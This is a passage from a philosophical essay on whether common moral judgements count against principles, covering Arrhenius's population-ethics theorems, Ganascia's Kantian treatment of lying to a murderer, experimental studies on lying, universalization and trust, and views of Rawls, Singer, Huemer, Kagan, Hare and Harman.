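6. **No anti-egalitarian conclusion.** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

An example with numbers shows how the conditions collide. Let 100 be an excellent life, let 1 to 4 be lives barely worth living, and let −1 be a slightly bad life. Suppose that ten people are enough for condition 3 and also for condition 4. (If a principle needs more than ten, the other numbers can grow to match.)

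| | Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2,020 people at 2 | it is equal, and its average is higher (2 against 1.98): condition 6 |
| Q | 20 people at 100 and 2,000 at 1 | R replaces the 2,000 good lives with a bad one: condition 5 |
| R | 20 people at 100 and one at −1 | ten excellent lives and a slightly bad one against eleven poor ones: condition 3 |
| S | 10 people at 100 and 11 at 4 | conditions 2, 4 and 6, as explained below |
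| T | 10 people at 100 and 2,010 at 3 | |

Conditions 2, 4 and 6 together imply that S is at least as good as T. By condition 4, ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. By condition 6, those 2,020 people are at least as good as T, which has the same size but is unequal and has a lower average, so the ten people alone are also at least as good as T. Suppose that S were worse than T. Then S would also be worse than the ten people alone, which means that it would be bad to add eleven people at 4 to them. But by condition 2, it would be at least as bad to add 2,010 people at 3, so S would be at least as good as T, which contradicts the supposition.

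Together, the comparisons in the table imply that P is at least as good as T. But P and T both contain 2,020 people, and everyone in T is better off than everyone in P, so T is better than P by condition 1. No ranking can therefore satisfy all the conditions.

Arrhenius himself names a possible weak point, which is that the proof requires every two populations to be comparable. Somebody could hold that a few excellent lives and many poor ones are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. His theorem from 2011 does without this assumption. It also replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a condition only slightly stronger than a ban on the very repugnant one, so it applies even to people who have made their peace with Parfit's two trillion. Its other conditions are roughly these:

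- Everyone's being equally well off is better than everyone's being worse off.
- A slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh large losses for any number of people.
- It can be worth making one person slightly worse off to bring enough others up to his level.
- There is some number of bad lives that would be no better to add than any number of good ones.

### What has to go

The theorems prove that some of these judgements are false, if populations have a ranking at all, but not which ones. Total utilitarians give up the ban on the repugnant conclusion, and those who adopt a critical level give up the ban on the sadistic conclusion. One can also deny the framework. Huemer mentions that Peter Geach and Thomson reject the idea that one world can be simply better than another, rather than better for somebody or for some purpose. The later theorem also assumes that a finite number of small steps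 leads from any level of welfare to any other. One could deny this by holding that no series of slight losses turns an excellent life into a poor one.

The result also applies to explicit rankings. A person who compared all possible populations case by case, without a formula, would still violate one of the conditions if the comparisons were transitive. Ganascia could save the friend in his Aristotelian program by adding one line, but adding lines can't remove every unpopular verdict in population ethics. Giving up economy of premises therefore doesn't always lead to acceptable conclusions.

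But the conditions concern only how many people there are and how well they live, not whether you may lie to a murderer, and nobody has shown that common judgements about lying conflict in the same way. Total utilitarianism and Ganascia's program for Constant both select the lie. Each has unwelcome results elsewhere, but you can consistently refuse to kill the surgeon's healthy patient and still lie to the Gestapo. To show that the denunciation is unavoidable, someone would have to prove that a few judgements about truth and trust, shared by nearly everyone, can't all be true unless you must give up your friend. Ganascia's Kantian program doesn't prove this, because it yields that verdict only if one ignores who is listening and rules out silence.

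## Whether common rejection counts against a principle

Ganascia objected that many people will not agree with the conclusion of Kant's theory. As an argument against the theory, this objection would run as follows:

1. The principle and the facts of the case together entail that you must tell the pursuers where your friend is.
2. It is not true that you must tell them.
3. So the principle is false.

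Ganascia stipulates the facts, so they are not in question. The first premise is doubtful, since a Kantian can avoid the denunciation by mentioning the murderer in the maxim, or by keeping silent if that is permitted. Even if the first premise is true, the second is open to dispute. Most readers will probably find it obvious, but a strict Kantian won't. Their disagreement with him doesn't show that he is wrong without the further claim that a verdict is probably wrong if most people reject it on reflection.

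Common rejection does not always count against a principle. Many societies accepted slavery, and Arrhenius's theorem shows that some widely shared judgements about populations are false if populations can be ranked at all. Kant warned in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) against deriving morality from examples. But he also claimed there that ordinary people already judge by his principle, even though they don't state it abstractly. That claim would be harder to defend if most of them reached the opposite verdict to the principle's.

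### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that each person has the same probability p of judging a verdict correctly, independently of everybody else. If k people reject the verdict and m accept it, their judgements favour "the verdict is wrong" over "the verdict is right" by a factor of

```
(p / (1 - p))^(k - m)
```

If eight people out of ten reject the denunciation and each has a 60% chance of being right, the factor is 1.5⁶, or about 11. If the chance is 50%, the factor is 1 and their agreement is not evidence either way. If it is only 40%, the same agreement favours the denunciation by about 11 to 1.

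Independence matters just as much. If all eight took their opinion from the same teacher, they count as one person against the two who disagree. The factor is then 1.5⁻¹, so the evidence slightly favours the denunciation, even though 80% of the group rejects it.

Common rejection of a principle is good evidence against it only if people are fairly reliable about the cases it applies to and don't all share the same source of error. Philosophers who disagree about the value of ordinary moral judgements mostly disagree about whether these two conditions hold.

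### Lies that people accept

Experiments on milder lies give some idea of which lies people accept. In *Community standards of deception* (2022), the psychologist Emma Levine found that people think a lie is ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt the listener and do them little good in the long run. Chicago Booth's summary of her research, *eight ways lying seen as moral*, describes an experiment about a manager who has a list of employees to dismiss within a month. One of them drops in on a Friday afternoon and asks for news. Just under 23% of participants thought the manager could lie, but 52% did when the employee was getting married the next day.

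Another of her experiments separately varied how harmful and how useful the truth was (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*).

| Does the truth hurt at once? | Is it useful later? | Participants who thought lying more ethical |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | 10.9% |
| no | no | 19.0% |
| no | yes | 6.0% |

If so many people would lie to protect somebody's honeymoon, most would presumably lie to protect somebody's life. This is an inference, because the lies in Levine's study benefit the person who hears them, while a lie to the Gestapo benefits somebody else at the listener's expense. A third of participants preferred the truth even when it was painful and useless, so Kant's strictness about lying is not as eccentric as his critics sometimes suggest.

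### Honesty without looking

Jensen and colleagues noticed that people who accept particular lies also tend to say that honesty is the best policy, and they tried to explain why. In their first experiment, 199 people read about an employee who is about to give an important presentation and asks a colleague about his ill-fitting suit. One group judged two versions of the story. If the employee couldn't change his suit, 55% thought lying was the most ethical choice, and if he could, 78% thought honesty was. In this group, 44% gave different answers to the two versions, so for them the right answer depended on whether he could change it.

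The other group didn't know whether he could change, and one of the options was that the colleague should find out before answering. One would expect about 44% to choose this, but only 29% did. Most (58%) said the colleague should simply tell the truth.

The second experiment, with 240 participants, used a game in which a player tosses a coin and reports the result to the experimenter. The report determines whether a third person gains or loses a dollar, and a lie is as likely to help that person as the truth is. This is closer to the hidden-friend case, since a player who lies deceives one person and affects another. Some participants learned about a player who reported the toss honestly without finding out how the report would affect the third person. Others learned about a player who asked to find out first, but they were not told what he then reported. Participants rated the first player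 as more moral (4.37 versus 4.06 on a seven-point scale). They also relied more on his advice when guessing how much money was in a jar, moving on average 68% of the way towards his estimate, compared with 52% for the other player.

The difference in moral ratings is small, and Jensen and colleagues calculate that an experiment of this size had only a 56% chance of detecting it. But they found the same preference across their five main experiments.

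Their explanation is that people care more about preventing harmful lies than about allowing kind ones. They quote ratings from Levine and Schweitzer's *Are liars ethical?* (2014) that show how this could work. In that study, a player could make $2 and leave a partner with nothing, or make $1.75 and leave the partner with $1. The generous option required a lie in some rounds and the truth in others.

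| | The partner gains | The partner gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The player tells the truth | 5.59 | 4.31 |
| The player lies | 4.80 | 3.16 |

If the two kinds of round are equally common, a player who always tells the truth helps the partner in half the rounds and has an average rating of 4.95. A player who checks first averages about 5.20 by always helping the partner, or about 3.74 by always taking the extra money. By these ratings, the player who never checks is the better choice unless you are at least 83% sure that the other would use the information to help the partner.

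People can therefore approve of a kind lie and still reasonably prefer to deal with somebody who doesn't consider lying. Jensen and colleagues found that this preference also weakens when it is certain that checking will not lead to a harmful lie. In Ganascia's version of the case, you already know what telling the truth would do, and nobody suspects you of lying to the Gestapo for money. So these experiments give no reason to think people would want you to denounce your friend, but they help explain why people might respect the rule that leads Kant to say you must.

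### Universalization in ordinary judgement

People also use a form of universalization themselves. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) examines problems in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In one of them, twenty people are fishing on a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. The lake can support a few people using it, but if more than seven do, all the fish will die. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

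In one version, nobody else is interested in the hook, and 76% of participants thought that John could use it. In the other, everybody else would like to use it but refrains for the sake of the fish, and only 44% thought that he could. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, but the result would differ if everyone felt free to do the same. The analysis included about 600 of the 1,000 people recruited, because the others failed questions that checked whether they had understood and accepted the story.

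Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that a person judges an act acceptable.

```
P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) - U(n)) + β))
```

Here n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, U(n) is how well things would go if they all did it, and U(0) is how well things would go if nobody did. τ is how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgement, and β is a general leaning towards condemning or permitting. The formula avoids one absurd result of asking what would happen if everybody did something. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but n is small because few people want to become one, even though everybody is already free to.

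This differs somewhat from Kant's test on the practical reading, which considers only the agent's own purpose. A further experiment described John, who runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that will kill the fish if everybody uses it. His business would be fine even then, so his purpose would survive. 71% of people thought he could use the oil when nobody else was interested in it, but only 42% thought so when everybody was. People seemed to be considering everyone's welfare, as a utilitarian choosing rules would.

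In the case of the hidden friend, the formula supports the lie. If everyone hiding somebody from killers felt free to lie to the killers, fugitives would be much better off, and the killers would merely be frustrated. A person could therefore ask what would happen if everybody did the same, take the answer seriously, and still reject Ganascia's Kantian verdict.

But many people don't universalize even where it makes a difference. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about several levels of interest in the hook, 55% always permitted John to use it and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly at the number of users that would harm the lake. Levine and colleagues also think universalization is the wrong way to judge some acts, such as betraying a friend. The trouble with giving up a guest doesn't seem to be what would happen if everybody did it.

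### Whom people trust

A third group of experiments concerns the person who follows the rule. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used the footbridge case, in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway tram would save five others. Participants learned how other people had answered. Some had said that killing is just wrong, and others that it is better to save five lives than one. Psychologists call the first answer deontological and the second utilitarian or consequentialist.

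Everett and colleagues then had participants play a trust game, in which you give some of your money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. In a version with real money and 144 participants, people gave 59% of their money to a partner who had refused to push the man and 40% to one who had approved of pushing him.

People did not always favour the partner who condemned the killing, though. The experiment had 740 participants across both cases. In the switch case, where you can divert the tram onto a track with one person on it, participants did not give significantly more to either kind of partner. In another experiment, an injured soldier is caught in a trap and begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. The commander can prevent this only by killing him. The 145 participants gave 64% of their money to a partner who thought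 the commander should kill the soldier, and 51% to one who said that killing is just wrong. Yet they rated the second partner as more moral.

Later studies make the general claim about trust look weaker. FORRT's replication register lists a successful replication from 2017 in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that people mainly trust those who agree with them. Their study had a final sample of 930 people and used 32 versions of a dilemma about a military hospital, where a doctor can save several patients from gas by venting it into a room with one soldier.

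Participants gave more of their ten credits to partners who agreed with them than to partners who didn't. The difference was about 2.7 credits among participants who would vent the gas and about 1.5 among those who wouldn't. Most participants favoured venting, so overall they trusted utilitarians more. Everett and colleagues had looked for an effect of agreement and found that it did not explain their results. Bostyn and colleagues used only one basic story in their main study, but a smaller pilot study that included the footbridge case showed the same pattern.

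Trust in people who follow rules may also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018) compared how much players trusted people who opposed a sacrifice with how those people behaved, and found that they were no more trustworthy than people who supported it. So such trust is weak evidence that a person who follows a rule is reliable, and even weaker evidence that the rule is true.

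### Adjusting principles and judgements together

Many philosophers think that judgements about cases should count, but that none should be final. John Rawls describes a method of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You begin with your considered judgements, the ones you make when you are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you have less reason to keep, and you continue until your principles and judgements agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

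This method explains why the case of the hidden friend was a reasonable worry but not an instant refutation. The judgement that you may lie seems to meet Rawls's conditions, since somebody reading about the case is calm, knows the facts and gains nothing either way. But a principle that explained many other judgements well could still give you a reason to give up that judgement.

Norman Daniels, in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, you fit principles only to your judgements, as someone does who drops Kant's theory for Constant's simply because Constant permits the lie. In the wide version, you also consider background theories, such as theories about what people are like or what a society needs, and these must have some support apart from the judgements in question. Kant's claim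 that the smallest exception would make contracts useless is such a theory. If it were true, it would be a serious reason to reconsider whether the lie is permissible, but the example of extorted promises suggests that it is false.

The main objection is that coherence doesn't make beliefs true, since a set of prejudices can be perfectly coherent. Richard Brandt complained in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that the method only rearranges beliefs nobody has shown to be credible. Daniels replies that the background theories can expose prejudices, and that it is too early to demand a full account of why moral judgements are reliable. The first part of this reply is good. A slave owner who tried to make his views fit what he could learn about the people he enslaved would have had to give up many of those views. But someone whose initial judgements are all badly wrong may choose background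 theories that suit them. The method therefore works only if people are reasonably likely to judge correctly to begin with.

### Doubts about judgements on cases

Peter Singer thinks that p is low for many of our judgements about cases. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), he suggests that they may come from abandoned religions, distorted attitudes to sex, or customs that helped groups survive in circumstances that no longer exist. He argues that a moral theory should not have to match them. *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) adds evidence from brain imaging. People condemn pushing the man off the footbridge but accept diverting the tram, and Singer thinks this is because our ancestors could only harm each other at close range, so we evolved a strong reaction to pushing but not to switches. That would be a shared source of error, so the agreement of millions of people because of it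 would be little more evidence than one person's judgement.

This argument is strong where the explanation is correct, but experiments by Everett and colleagues suggest that the explanation is incomplete for the footbridge case. They also tried a version in which you use a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor. Of 101 participants, 61% still rejected the sacrifice, compared with about 70% when you have to push him and fewer than 30% when you divert the tram. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that most of the difference between pushing the man and diverting the tram has some cause other than the push, perhaps that the man's body is the means of stopping the tram.

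Selim Berker raises a deeper problem in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). To dismiss a reaction because it responds to physical closeness, you have to assume that closeness doesn't matter morally. That assumption is a moral judgement, and brain scans are not evidence for it. Singer could accept this and reply that the assumption is much safer than the judgement it discredits, which seems right in the case of closeness.

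Singer's argument does not seem to discredit the common judgement that it is wrong to denounce a friend to his killers. Evolution may have made us too loyal to our friends, but giving up a stranger who knocked an hour ago seems hardly better. A utilitarian who ignores all such reactions also concludes that you should lie. The judgement therefore has support that does not depend on the instincts Singer distrusts, whereas many common reactions to trolley problems lack such support.

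Michael Huemer, who defended the repugnant conclusion, distrusts moral judgements more selectively. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), he argues that emotions, culture and self-interest easily distort judgements about concrete cases and about familiar kinds of acts. Very abstract judgements can also mislead, because we may accept a generalization after thinking of only the typical instances. He puts most trust in formal judgements, which constrain a theory without implying that anything is good or bad. One example is transitivity. Another is that if two acts are each permissible whether or not you do the other, it is permissible to do both.

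A Kantian may welcome Huemer's preference for formal judgements, since Kant's principle is supposed to be formal too. But the formal judgement that nearly everybody accepts is that what is right for one person is right for anybody in exactly similar circumstances. This is compatible with a rule that permits everyone to lie to murderers as well as with one that forbids it. Condemning such lies requires stronger premises, such as the claim that all lies are relevantly alike. People accept generalizations like that while thinking of lies in shops and courtrooms rather than lies to murderers. Huemer's preference therefore protects transitivity much better than it protects Kant's rule about lying.

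Shelly Kagan raises more general doubts in *Thinking about Cases* (2001). He observes that philosophers treat their reactions to cases somewhat like scientific observations. We have reasons to trust our eyes, since we know a fair amount about how they work and when they fail, but we have no comparable account of how anybody would detect that an act is wrong. People's reactions also conflict, so everyone has to admit that many are mistaken, but we have no good explanation of which ones. Kagan nevertheless recognizes how hard it is to do moral philosophy without relying on these reactions.

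Kagan's demand that we explain why our moral judgements are reliable applies to principles as well. Nobody has explained how we would detect that one may act only on universalizable maxims. If we set aside every judgement whose reliability we can't explain, we lose the principle along with the objection to it. Kagan's argument is therefore a reason to be less confident about both, and gives the Kantian no advantage over his critics. A weaker reply is that people rightly trusted their eyes long before anybody understood optics. They could also check what they saw by touching it or walking towards it, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a moral judgement.

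### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare takes common judgements seriously without letting them refute a principle. He separates two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules such as "don't lie" and "keep your promises", which they learned as children and feel strongly about. They need such rules because they have little time and limited information, and tend to make exceptions in their own favour. At the critical level, they ask which rules to teach and what to do when rules conflict. Hare thinks the answers are utilitarian and depend on giving equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected.

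On this view, if a case makes utilitarianism look monstrous, your reaction may show only that you were brought up well. A surgeon who felt no horror at killing a healthy patient for his organs would be dangerous, even if killing the patient would be best in some imaginary situation.

The hidden-friend case fits his account well. You have learned not to lie and not to betray people who trust you, but here you can't avoid both. So you move to the critical level, compare your friend's life with the disappointment of the people who want to kill him, and lie. You may still feel uncomfortable afterwards, which would be a sign that you are an honest person.

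This also provides the most plausible defence of a strict rule against lying. Jensen and colleagues found that people rely more on those who don't stop to calculate, so there are good critical reasons to teach a simple rule and to become someone who rarely questions it. A rule can be worth teaching even if following it is sometimes wrong. The common rejection of the denunciation therefore counts against Kant's claim that "don't lie" has no exceptions, but not against teaching the rule.

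Bernard Williams objected, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and elsewhere, that one person can't easily live on both levels. If you believe that your honesty is only a useful habit, you will be tempted to drop it whenever it seems less useful, and if you don't believe this, you have lost sight of what is supposed to justify it. Hare replied that people manage such things all the time. A soldier can obey orders under fire and question the training manual when he gets home. This is partly right, but the soldier has quiet periods in which to think, while the householder has to leave the intuitive level with the Gestapo standing in front of him.

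Hare can explain away the reaction to a fantastic case, but people in occupied Europe actually hid fugitives and had to answer the police. A principle that gave them the wrong advice would fail in the kind of situation where people need one.

### Fit and simplicity

Even if common judgements are good evidence, a principle may not have to match every one of them. Suppose you have judged ten lies. You thought it was wrong to tell the first nine, which were to customers, courts, friends and so on, but right to tell the tenth, which was to the Gestapo. In an eleventh case, some thugs who want to beat your friend, though not kill him, ask you where he is.

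| Method | Judgements it fits | Verdict on lying to the thugs |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table of the ten judgements | 10 | none |
| Lying is always wrong | 9 | wrong |
| Lying is wrong unless it prevents a murder | 10 | wrong |
| Lying is wrong unless it stops somebody from wronging another person | 10 | not wrong |

The lookup table fits the ten judgements perfectly, but ten yes-or-no judgements can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and a table can be written to fit any of them. The rule that lying is always wrong agrees with at least nine of the ten judgements in only 11 of those patterns. If you chose that rule before you judged the cases, and your judgements were random, it would do this well only about 1% of the time. Its success with nine cases is therefore some evidence that it captures something real, and it also applies to the eleventh case.

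This is an advantage of an economical principle, and a reason not to give one up at the first bad verdict. The tenth judgement may be the mistake. But the two rules with exceptions also give a verdict on the eleventh case, and they fit all ten judgements. How much should the one misfit count against the economical principle?

Suppose that each of your judgements has a probability e of being mistaken, independently of the others. Your judgement about the Gestapo is mistaken if the first rule is correct, but not if one of the rules with exceptions is, so it favours each of those rules over the first by (1 − e)/e to 1. If e is 10%, this ratio is 9 to 1, and someone who still prefers the first rule has to think it was more than nine times as plausible to start with. If e is 1%, they have to think it was more than 99 times as plausible. People are usually much surer that they may lie to the Gestapo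 than about most moral questions, so e is probably small here unless Singer or Kagan is right about such judgements in general.

The simple rule may deserve some initial preference. A long rule has more parts that could be false, and its author may have added them only to fit mistaken judgements. The exception for murder looks somewhat like such an addition, because it fits the tenth case exactly but still forbids a lie that would save your friend from a beating. The exception for wronging another person isn't any longer, and it handles the case of the thugs better because it includes a reason for the exception. But nobody has shown that moral truths are simple, and it would be strange to hand over a friend because the rule that protects him has an extra clause.

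### Judging without a principle

All but one of the methods in the table use past judgements to find a rule and then apply the rule to the new case. Gilbert Harman argues in *Moral Particularism and Transduction* (2005) that finding a rule may be unnecessary. He draws on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a method that learns from examples will do on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik, one of its founders, distinguished induction from transduction. Induction goes from examples to a general rule and then from the rule to new cases, while transduction goes directly from the examples to the particular new cases that need an answer. Transduction can sometimes do better when there are few examples, because it doesn't have to settle any other cases.

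Suppose you place lies on a scale from 0 to 10 according to how bad the listener's plans are. You have judged only that a lie at 0 is wrong and that a lie at 10 is right, and you now have to judge one at 6. If you go by the nearest example, the lie at 6 is right, since 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. But suppose you also have to judge lies at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A method that looks for natural groups would divide the cases at the gap between 6 and 10, and so classify the lie at 6 as wrong. This method's answer for 6 depends on which other new cases have come up, so it doesn't begin by finding a fixed rule for every point on the scale.

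Harman concludes that a person might be justified in making a moral judgement without accepting, even unconsciously, a general principle that implies it. This supports part of particularism. Ganascia cites Harman for the stronger view that morals can only be based on singular cases, but the argument from transduction shows at most that someone can judge well without a principle. It doesn't settle whether there are true principles that she doesn't use.

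The argument also assumes that the examples are mostly correct, so it can't be used to answer Singer or Kagan. Somebody must decide which cases resemble each other, and the method will give a poor answer if a lie to the Gestapo counts as similar to a lie to the tax office because both are lies to officials. This is another form of the problem of how to describe the act. The usual results in learning theory also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and they guarantee only a low average error rate. Someone who has learned about lying entirely from shops and courtrooms may judge very well there, with or without a principle, and still have little reason to trust her method when the Gestapo come to her door.
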